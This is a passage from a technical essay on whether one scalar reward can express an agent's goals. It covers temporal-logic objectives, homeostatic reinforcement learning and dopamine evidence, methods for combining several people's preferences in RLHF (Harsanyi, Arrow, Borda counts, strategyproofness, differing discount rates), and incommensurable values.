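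Writing the goal in logic doesn't remove the difficulty of learning it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin studied when an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after an amount of experience that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. They proved that this is possible if and only if the goal is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps settles whether a run has satisfied it. "Reach Y within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually Y" and "never X" are not. An agent that has tried a route to Y for a million steps without arriving can't tell whether the route is a dead end or has a one in a billion chance of success per step. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for "never X" and "eventually Y".

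This result applies to every learning algorithm, so it does not favour critics of scalar reward, but it gives designers on both sides a reason to set deadlines. With a deadline of 100 steps, a scalar reward can reproduce the goal exactly even with discounting, because the designer can raise the reward for later arrivals to cancel the discount. At a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for arriving on the last permitted step would have to be about 34,000 times the reward for arriving on the first.

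## What animal motivation shows

Designers wrote all the goals discussed so far, but animals became intelligent while pursuing goals that nobody wrote, so both sides cite them as evidence. Silver and colleagues explain a squirrel's abilities as the result of pursuing a single reward, a full stomach. Vamplew and colleagues argue that if separate rewards matter as much as they claim, evolution should have produced animals that learn from several rewards, and they find that it did.

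Evidence from animals can only partly answer whether one reward is enough for an artificial agent. If a squirrel learned everything from one reward, this would show that one reward can be enough for a creature whose body and instincts evolution had already shaped, but an artificial agent may start with far less. If the squirrel learned from ten rewards, one might still be enough, since evolution may have favoured ten only for faster learning. Evidence from animals can refute a claim that something is impossible, and it can suggest designs to test in machines.

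### Many drives in one body

Vamplew and colleagues distinguish evolution's single criterion, reproductive success, from the motivations of the animals it produces. An animal need not represent that criterion in its brain. It feels hunger, thirst, sexual desire and attachment to its young, and satisfying these leads to reproduction. Even its desire for salt at a given moment depends on several signals, which come from taste receptors, sensors that register what it has swallowed, and detectors that monitor the concentration of its blood.

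Vamplew and colleagues argue that drives such as pain and hunger work on time scales too different for one reward signal to combine. Pain calls for an immediate response, while a hungry animal can wait hours or days. The trade-off between drives also shifts, since food becomes more valuable as the animal gets hungrier. They accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent something like a common currency, but argue that the exchange rate between it and each drive keeps changing with the state of the body.

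The argument from time scales is weak, because a single reward can change quickly for one reason and slowly for another. Suppose a thorn in the foot lowers an animal's reward by 5 at every step and hunger lowers it by 0.1. An animal that maximises total reward will pull out the thorn before it looks for food. Time scales would be a problem for scalar reward if animals discounted pain and hunger at different rates, because their plans could then change over time, as happened with the assistant that discounted lies differently from sales. Vamplew and colleagues offer no evidence that animals discount this way.

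A defender of scalar reward can also argue that evolution produced every known intelligence by selecting for one thing, so optimising a single quantity can lead to intelligence. But evolution selects among organisms over many generations, whereas Silver and colleagues' claim is about what an individual squirrel maximises. Evolution also gave animals many drives, and an example from Vamplew and colleagues helps explain why. In it, a team of rovers looking for life on another planet learns very slowly from a single reward at the end of the mission, and much faster from short-term rewards for activities that tend to lead to success.

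The better reply is that an animal has only one body, so it can't go to food on a hill and water in a valley at the same time. Something in it must weigh hunger against thirst.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how this weighing could produce a single reward. Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. Their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, has three parts:

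- The set point is the ideal level of every variable the body regulates.
- The drive is the distance between the body's current state and the set point.
- The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. An outcome that increases the drive is a punishment.

Suppose an animal regulates food and water, with a set point of 10 for each, and its current levels are 2 for food and 8 for water. If its drive is the straight-line distance from the set points, the drive is √(8² + 2²), or about 8.25. One unit of food would reduce it to √(7² + 2²), or about 7.28, for a reward of about 0.97. One unit of water would reduce it only to about 8.06, for a reward of about 0.18. The table repeats the calculation for other states of the body.

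| Food and water levels | Drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 8.25 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 8 and 8 | 2.83 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 8 and 2 | 8.25 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 8 | 2 | −0.24 | 1 |

Food is worth about five times as much as water in the first row and about a fifth as much in the third, so the exchange rate shifts as Vamplew and colleagues describe. Yet the reward is always one number, calculated by the same formula. The same mouthful of food gives a reward of 0.97 in one state and −0.24 in another, so the agent can predict its reward only if the state it observes includes the levels in its body. These levels serve the same purpose here as the record of past rewards did for risk-averse goals. Silver and colleagues' definitions allow this, because they count the body as part of the environment.

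This undermines the argument from shifting exchange rates, at least for drives that have a set point. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not cover rewards without one, such as social contact or novelty, and that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their young. Vamplew and colleagues list social contact as a basic drive, so the theory addresses only part of their case.

### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

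Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. Each reward is the difference between two successive drives, so the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

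D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1, so the return is highest when the total discounted deviation, the sum in the second bracket, is lowest.

Suppose an animal's drive is 8 and γ is 0.9. A direct plan lowers the drive to 4 and then to 0, earning 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6. A roundabout plan raises it to 10, then lowers it to 4 and then to 0, earning −2 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.64. Without discounting, both plans would earn 8, because later falls in the drive cancel any rise. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future: an animal that didn't would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour.

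The proof covers only paths that end at the set point. If death simply ended the rewards, a starving animal whose drive could only rise would do best to die at once, because each further hour of hunger would be a punishment. The corridor robot had a similar reason to fall down the stairs. To avoid this, the designer of an artificial agent would have to count death as a very large deviation.

The equivalence also fails if the animal misjudges what an outcome does for its body. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate this effect from taste and smell. That would explain why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharine, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant bonus to its reward. If the set point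 is 10, the drive is the square of the deviation from it, each bite adds 1 unit and the bonus is 4, the animal behaves as if its set point were 12, so it overeats.

### Caution and foresight from one reward

The general formula for the drive raises each deviation to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. When n and m are both 2, this is straight-line distance. If n > m > 1, the reward reproduces several familiar patterns. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and a strong need makes unrelated rewards less attractive, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

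The animal is also cautious about risk without a separate objective for caution, because its reward is a concave function of the amount it eats, like the square root used earlier. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit. An animal 4 units short therefore gets a reward of 16 − 4 = 12 from 2 certain units of food, but only 8 on average from an even chance of 4 units or nothing.

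Foresight requires learning as well as a drive. In an experiment published in 1980, researchers gave rats a cue and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that maximised its reward learned the same response, because a small deviation early on prevented a larger one later. A system that only corrected present deviations would not raise body temperature until it had fallen.

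These results support Silver and colleagues' claim that one reward can produce varied behaviour, but the choice of reward matters. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues found that rewarding an agent only for capturing food did not lead it to regulate its internal state. A reward for minimising hunger, as in Silver and colleagues' squirrel example, is more suitable.

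### Needs an animal has never felt

One experiment is harder to explain by a single learned value. Rats learned that one lever went with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. Researchers then induced a state that mimics severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, and the rats immediately approached the salt lever. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard temporal-difference learning can't explain this. That method gradually adjusts one value estimate for each situation, so the rats should have avoided the salt lever until they had tasted the salt again and found it rewarding.

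Their model instead learns a separate value for each type of reward and multiplies that value by the animal's current need for the reward. Suppose the sweet lever delivers 1 unit of sugar and the salty one 1 unit of salt, and the animal's needs are 1 for sugar and −2 for salt. The levers are then worth 1 and −2. If the need for salt rises to 3, the salty lever becomes worth 3 without new learning. The self-driving car that recorded minutes and litres separately had the same advantage.

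Millidge and colleagues prove that their model gives the same values as standard learning from a single reward when needs stay constant. The separate values therefore help when needs change, but the animal still ranks its options by one number at any given moment.

A defender of scalar reward could instead explain the result by planning. If a rat remembers that the lever brings salt, and its brain can calculate how much salt would reduce its present drive, it can work out the reward in a bodily state it has never been in. Millidge and colleagues doubt that such planning fully explains the behaviour. They regard it as computationally complex and dependent on the cortex, while fruit flies, which have no cortex, also adapt their behaviour to their needs. If they are right, separate values let an animal pursue a changing scalar reward with less computation. The experiment is then evidence about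 how animals learn, and does not settle what a scalar reward can express.

### One learner or four

An animal could weigh its competing needs in the reward or when it chooses an action. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two. Its agents moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent could see the resources in the nine squares around it and the levels of four internal variables. Each level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, rose with the amount of the matching resource on the agent's square and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each agent learned over a single run of 30,000 steps.

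One type of agent was a single neural network that received Keramati and Gutkin's reward for all four needs together. The other consisted of four smaller networks, or modules, each rewarded for only one need. Each module estimated the value of every possible move, and the agent added up these estimates and usually chose the move with the highest total. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

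The single learner did better the more random moves it made at the start, in tests that ranged from 1 to 10,000 moves. The modular agent matched or beat the best single learners after only one random move. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions provide exploration for the others. When the water module controls the agent, it takes the agent to places where the food module would never have taken it.

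Halfway through another test run, the researchers fixed the fourth variable at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. On average across 50 agents of each type, the modular agent kept the other three variables steady, while the single learner's control of them deteriorated with no clear recovery.

This test is weaker evidence against scalar reward than it appears, because the two types of agent had differently shaped rewards. With n = 4 and m = 2, the single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all the deviations, while each module's drive was the square of one deviation. Suppose the first three variables are each 1 away from their set points. If the fourth is at its set point, correcting one of the three earns the single learner a reward of about 0.32. If the fourth is stuck at 20, the same correction earns the learner about 0.002. The module responsible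 for the corrected variable earns 1 in both cases.

Some of the single learner's trouble may therefore come from the formula for the drive, in which one extreme need makes the others count for little. A single learner whose drive was the sum of the four squares would also earn 1 for the correction, and its reward would still be scalar. The 2022 comparison doesn't separate the effect of having modules from the effect of this formula.

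The same researchers extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), simulating a variety of environments. Modular agents coped well with changing conditions, even as the number of needs grew. The researchers attribute this to the agents' built-in exploration and more efficient representation of the task. This is good evidence that dividing up the learning can help an artificial agent. It doesn't show that the agent's overall goal can't be expressed as one number, since Dulberg and colleagues scored the 2022 agents by a single number, the average deviation per step across all four variables.

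### Whether dopamine carries one signal or many

Brain recordings could show more directly whether animals learn from a single reward signal. Some neurons in the midbrain release a chemical called dopamine. On the standard theory, dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. A monkey that expects 3 drops of juice has an error of 2 if it receives 5 drops and 0 if it receives 3. If dopamine neurons broadcast the same error throughout the brain, the animal would have something close to a scalar learning signal.

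Several recent studies found more variety in dopamine signals than this. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey that saw pictures predicting various amounts of juice or banana. The neurons' activity reflected the overall value of the reward, but some responded more to pictures that predicted food and others to pictures that predicted juice. Millidge and colleagues call the test preliminary because the sample is small. *System-wide dissociation of reward and aversive dopaminergic signals* describes recordings from many parts of the mouse brain, in which responses to reward were widespread but responses to unpleasant events were confined to particular regions. The paper favours a vector-valued account of dopamine. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found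 that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value.

Differences among dopamine neurons do not by themselves imply that an animal has several objectives. Neuroscience News reports work at the Champalimaud Foundation in which different dopamine neurons together represented a map of the size and timing of possible rewards. An agent with a single reward could also use such a map, as distributional reinforcement learning does. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* accepts that dopamine neurons respond to movement, arousal and striking stimuli, but argues that this does not challenge the role of their prediction errors in maximising reward.

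The standard theory has also gained support. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments that Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard had presented in a preprint. The researchers taught mice to associate a smell with direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons instead of with water. They concluded that two types of neuron are enough to compute the prediction error. Untrained mice showed similar responses, which suggests that the calculation is built into the circuit.

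Vamplew and colleagues argue that even if one chemical carried the error, evolution would have wired that signal to serve many objectives. But a single number that serves many objectives is what Silver and colleagues mean by a scalar reward, so Vamplew's group accepts the form of the signal and disputes only what goes into it. Uchida's experiment can't settle that dispute, because stimulating the neurons directly bypasses the stage at which a brain would weigh water against food. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, who was not involved in the study, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

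## Combining several people's goals into one reward

An animal's needs all belong to one body, so they can be weighted by how much each matters to that body's survival. A household robot or a chatbot may have several principals, the people or groups whose goals it should serve, and there is no comparable standard for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

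John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the best argument that one reward can still stand for all of them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for reinforcement learning with three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The group's preferences meet them too.
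- If every person is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's value for any option is therefore a weighted sum of the individual values plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation. This follows from the same linearity that produces Skalse and Abate's theorem on weighted sums.

The third condition is hard to reject, and it allows zero or negative weights. Pitis prefers this weak form because it lets the group oppose a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent. If the group must also prefer any option that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights are positive. The second condition is more controversial, because a parent who wants to toss a coin to decide which child gets a theatre ticket violates it.

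Suppose a robot sets the temperature for Alice, who likes warmth, and Bob, who likes the cold. As with the corridor robot's owner, each person's values come from their choices between gambles. The values run from 0 for that person's worst option to 1 for their best.

| Temperature | Alice's value | Bob's value | Sum | Sum with Bob's values times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 degrees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
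| 20 degrees | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| 22 degrees | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the robot chooses 20 degrees. If Bob's values are multiplied by ten, it chooses 18. Bob would make the same choices between lotteries on either scale, so his choices cannot show which scale is right. The theorem proves that weights exist, but somebody has to choose them by judging how much the temperature matters to Alice compared with Bob.

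A common way to avoid this judgement is to give everyone a scale from 0 to 1, as in the table. But the scales then depend on which options are available. Suppose the heating could also go to 28 degrees, which Alice would value at 0.5 and Bob would detest. On Bob's new scale, 28 degrees is worth 0, and 18, 20 and 22 degrees are worth 1, 0.96 and 0.9. The sums for 18, 20 and 22 degrees become 1, 1.56 and 1.9, so adding 28 degrees makes the robot switch to 22 degrees, even though 28 is nobody's favourite.

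The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose one slice of cake is left, and the robot can either toss a coin for it or give it to Alice if it rains tomorrow and to Bob if it doesn't. Alice is 90 per cent sure of rain and Bob is 90 per cent sure of a dry day, so both prefer the bet on the weather. A robot that weights them equally and uses a single probability of rain, whatever it is, scores both options the same. Pitis defends applying the robot's probabilities to everyone, because a bargain based on people's own beliefs serves them badly when the robot is better informed. This means the robot sometimes overrides what Alice and Bob both say they want.

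### What rankings leave out

Strength of preference is hard to measure, so many systems ask people only which options they prefer. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this information is too thin to support a satisfactory group ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, cite a version from 1972 by Robert Wilson. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any way, no rule for turning their rankings into one group ranking meets all of these conditions:

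- Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-imposition means that the rule does not fix the group's ranking of any two options in advance, whatever people think.
- Non-dictatorship means that the group's ranking does not always copy one person's ranking or always reverse it.

Harsanyi's weighted sum uses strengths of preference and not just rankings, so it is not a counterexample. With fixed weights and scales, adding an option never changes how the sum orders the others. When each person's preferences are scaled from 0 to 1, however, a new option can change that order, as happened with the 28-degree option.

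Arrow's theorem is about how a group arrives at a ranking. If the group accepts a rule that breaks one of the theorem's conditions, a scalar reward can still express the resulting ranking. Majority voting raises a more basic problem, because it may not produce a ranking at all.

### Majority cycles

Suppose three people rank three chatbot replies, A, B and C, from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can agree with all three majorities, for the same reason that none can represent one person's circular preferences.

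Liu and colleagues require only that the reward give the higher score to whichever of two replies a majority prefers, by any margin. They prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the designer can score each reply by the number of other replies that a majority likes less.

With three replies, about 6 per cent of all the ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. As the number of replies grows, a cycle becomes almost certain if at least three people rank them independently and at random. This holds if every ranking is equally likely, and also in a model where each person builds a ranking from the top down and better replies are more likely to come next.

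Real people's rankings aren't random in this way, since most people agree that a correct answer is better than gibberish. A cycle among poor replies also does little harm. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three replies form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth, called a Condorcet winner, to each of them. A reward can give this reply the highest score, so training would select it even though the reward gets one of the other comparisons wrong.

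Under the random models, however, Condorcet winners also become rare as the number of replies grows. Suppose one reply has ten times the weight of each of 1,000 rivals, and three people vote. Each voter prefers it to any given rival with probability 10/11, so a given rival wins at least two of the three votes about 2.3 per cent of the time. On average, about 23 of the 1,000 rivals therefore beat it.

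Adding up how strongly each person values each option removes the cycle. Suppose the first person values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 0.2, and the third at 0.2, 0 and 1. The totals are 1.2, 1.9 and 1.2, so B wins. B wins even though two of the three people prefer A to B, because one of those two only barely prefers A.

### Reward models as Borda counts

Developers of language models seldom measure how strongly people prefer one reply to another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce replies that score highly. Under the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer reply a to reply b with probability e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the score. The score does not depend on who made the comparison.

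Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what happens when people's preferences differ. In their example, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students with low incomes. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, which slightly pleases the majority and greatly harms the students who need it.

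In general, scores fitted to several people's preferences provably rank replies by Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer a reply to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The best fit makes each reply's total predicted win rate against the others equal to its total observed win rate. A reply's predicted total rises with its score, so a reply with a higher observed total gets a higher score.

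Borda counts can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In another example, 60 per cent of people value three replies A, B and C at 10, 3 and 2. Another 30 per cent value them at 0, 3 and 2, and the remaining 10 per cent at 0, 1 and 2. Sixty per cent of people prefer A to both B and C, and 90 per cent prefer B to C, which matches the order of the replies' average values. The Borda count nevertheless ranks B first.

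| Reply | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

The Borda counts include each reply's tie with itself, and the scores use C as the zero point. The reward model scores B highest, although A's average value is more than twice as high and a majority prefers A to each alternative. The model predicts that 54 per cent of people will prefer B to A. Without C among the replies, A would score highest. The result therefore depends on which replies the developers compare, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model's possible replies change as it learns.

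A more careful analysis of the same comparisons cannot always recover the averages. Suppose everyone values A at 0. If half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, B is better on average. If half value B at 1 and half at −3, A is better on average. In both cases half the people prefer A and half prefer B, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

These failures occur only under particular patterns of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the ranking matches average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply, as with ordinary random noise. They add that Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts students who need the grant but also limits the influence of people with dangerous obsessions.

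A partial remedy for hidden disagreement is to train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply. In a test that mixed comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness, differences between replies accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores from one version of the model. The figure was 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone. The method can therefore warn developers about such disagreement, but they still have to decide what to do about it.

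### Small groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove what they call an impossibility result about minorities in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They compare the reward a group would get from a model trained only for that group with the reward it gets from a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. If the group is distinctive enough, the gap is at least a constant times ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much more its preferences stand out than any other group's. With ε fixed, reducing the group's share from a half to a tenth raises this lower limit by 80 per cent.

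They also tested a single reward model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8 per cent | 70.4 per cent |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8 per cent | 48.8 per cent |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4 per cent | 45.2 per cent |
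| 10 to 1 | 71.6 per cent | 42.0 per cent |

Guessing would be right half the time, so at every ratio except the first the reward model was worse than useless to the minority.

Part of the theorem's gap would remain however many rewards the designer used, because one shared policy can't serve two groups with opposite goals as well as separate policies would. In another of the experiments, the groups' goals were compatible. Four fifths of the simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment, and one fifth wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote long, positive reviews, although short, positive ones would have satisfied everyone. A different scalar reward, such as a weighted sum with enough weight on brevity, might have produced those. The experiment is therefore better evidence against fitting one reward to pooled comparisons than against using one reward.

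### When people misreport their preferences

All of this assumes that people report their preferences honestly, but Borda count gives them a reason to lie. In the example with three replies, A loses to B. If just over a sixth of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count drops below A's and A wins. Here the lie raises the average value, but other people could lower it by lying in the same way.

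A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if voters may rank the options in any way, a strategyproof voting rule must either always choose one particular voter's favourite or only ever choose from one fixed pair of options. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses this theorem to prove that a strategyproof RLHF method with k labellers can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

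Suppose that ten labellers choose between two policies and the method always obeys the first labeller. That labeller values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.99, while the other nine value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The method chooses the first policy, which has an average value of 0.1, even though the second averages almost 1.

Methods that aren't strategyproof can also do badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method designed to maximise average welfare can produce almost none when a single labeller lies, in their example by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone. Asking for ratings, the most obvious way to collect strengths of preference, has a similar problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to honest ratings by least squares learns the average value of each reply, but labellers have a reason to exaggerate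 when their ratings are averaged.

The median resists exaggeration better than the average. If three people want temperatures of 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the average is about 20.3, and the third person can raise it to about 22.7 by asking for 30. The median stays at 20. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature of the agent's behaviour and takes the median for each feature, allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates. They prove that the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as that labeller makes more comparisons, as long as the comparisons cover the possible policies well.

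The proof assumes the agent can adjust every feature independently, which rules out many real trade-offs. A median also ignores how strongly the people on either side of it feel. If two people slightly want a feature and a third strongly opposes it, the median is still in favour of it.

### Principals with different patience

Harsanyi's theorem applies to complete futures, but an agent chooses one step at a time. Pitis shows that this causes problems when the principals discount the future differently. His example is one person's preferences for work and play, but the same numbers also apply to two principals.

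Suppose a robot can spend each evening playing games, which Bob wants, or doing repairs, which Alice wants. An evening of games is worth 0.5 to Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5. An evening of repairs is worth 0.3 to Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9. The robot gives Bob and Alice equal weight.

| Plan | Bob's value | Alice's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games every evening | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repairs every evening | 0 | 3 | 3 |
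| Games once, then repairs | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Games twice, then repairs | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play games tonight and do repairs from tomorrow. But if the weights stay equal, the robot faces the same choice every evening. It plays games each time and never does the repairs, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that, in general, no single Markovian reward can combine the goals of people who discount the future differently. He adds to Harsanyi's conditions the requirement that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices agree with tomorrow's preferences. If Alice has a discount factor of 0.9 and two futures differ only in what she gets, delaying both by a step multiplies the strength of her preference by 0.9, so the group's preference must be multiplied by 0.9 too. If Bob has a discount factor of 0.5, the same argument requires the group's preference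 to be multiplied by 0.5 when the futures differ only in what he gets. The group can't have both discount factors, so a single Markovian reward works only if everyone is equally patient.

Multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor at every step solves this. Equivalently, the robot can discount everything by 0.9 and treat an evening of games as worth 0.5 tonight, 0.28 tomorrow and 0.15 the day after, while repairs stay at 0.3. It then plays games once and does repairs afterward, as planned. The reward is still one number, but it depends on how much time has passed. State augmentation handles this by adding one number per person to the state.

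The drawback is that the first evening's preferences determine the choices on all later evenings. After ten evenings, Bob's weight has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of Alice's, although he enjoys games as much as ever. Pitis objects that later generations would have to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

He suggests that the agent gradually forget old weights. In his simulation, preferences shift over the first ten steps towards wanting a game every ten steps. An agent that forgets 2 per cent of the old weights at each step plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every ten steps. This plan is worth 3.198 by the first step's preferences, compared with 3.2 for the best plan. A designer could also impose one discount factor on everyone, but that would let someone else decide how patient Bob should be.

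### Lotteries, egalitarian rules and separate policies

Developers can replace scores with a model trained to predict how often people prefer one reply to another. Such a model can represent a cycle. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, two language models compete to produce the reply that people prefer, and their best strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In the cycle among three people, each model gives each reply a third of the time, as in rock paper scissors.

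Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes replies if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a model that fully maximises a single reward tends to settle on one reply. But if there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning always chooses it. In the Pell Grant example, where the choice is whether to mention the grant, it would never do so. Nash learning represents majorities faithfully but has no more information about strength of preference than an ordinary reward model. The theorem leaves out the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour, which can preserve some variety under either method.

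Chakraborty and colleagues instead maximise the reward of the worst-off group. Their method sorts users into groups by how they compare answers, fits a reward model for each group and repeatedly trains the language model on the reward of whichever group is doing worst. They measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. On one set of preferences, their method won 57.5 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other. Training with a single reward, on data split 10 to 1 between the groups, won 55.1 and 45.1 per cent of the time.

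This rule also depends on comparisons between people, since rescaling one group's reward can change which group is worst off. It can leave everyone else much worse off. If one policy gives 99 people a value of 1 and one person 0.1, while another gives everyone 0.2, the rule selects the second. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that it isn't strategyproof either.

Developers can avoid the compromise by training several policies. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, fit a separate reward model to each teacher's comparisons and then train a set of policies, each with a different weighting of the teachers. Each stakeholder picks the policy they like best. In four simulated control tasks with simulated teachers, the method came closest to an agent trained on the true rewards. (Conflicts can also arise within one person, and Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based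 Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a single expert label two options incomparable.)

The policies in LEMUR maximise weighted sums, so they can miss compromises like the mixed mine, which doesn't score highest under any weighted sum. Training many policies also takes more compute than training one. The approach suits a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, as long as its answers affect nobody else. It doesn't help Alice and Bob, because their room can have only one temperature.

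## Values that cannot be ranked on one scale

A person may be unable to rank two options even after learning everything relevant about them. This differs from Alice and Bob's disagreement about temperature, where each knows which one they prefer. A goal that leaves two options unranked violates the completeness axiom, so no scalar reward can represent it exactly.

### Two careers and 500 dollars

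The usual argument that such pairs exist compares two careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* takes its example from Joseph Raz, whose character could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. With an extra 500 dollars a year as the improvement, the argument has four steps:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with an extra 500 dollars a year is better than the same career without it.
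3. The legal career with the extra 500 dollars is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, which step 3 denies, so the original careers are not equally good.

No scalar reward can represent the preferences of someone who thinks neither music nor law is better, and who still doesn't prefer law when it comes with 500 dollars more. Music and law would need the same score, because neither is better. But music would also have to score at least as high as law with 500 dollars more, which scores higher than law alone. If music and law were equally good, the extra money would decide the choice, just as someone who doesn't mind which of two identical copies of a book they get will take the one with a banknote inside.

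Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument, although Leonard Savage had hinted at a version for preferences in 1954. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies it to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and caring for his mother. Even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still be hard, and a slightly larger contribution would not settle it.

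A person can have several objectives and still rank options on one scale. A shopper who is equally happy with three apples and four oranges or with one apple and seven oranges has two objectives and a settled rate of exchange between them. Ranking on one scale fails when a person has no such rate.

Step 3 rests on intuition, and an opponent can deny it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites two empirical papers that found evidence of gaps in people's preferences. But a gap in someone's preferences between two options doesn't prove that neither is in fact better.

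### Incommensurable, incomparable or on a par

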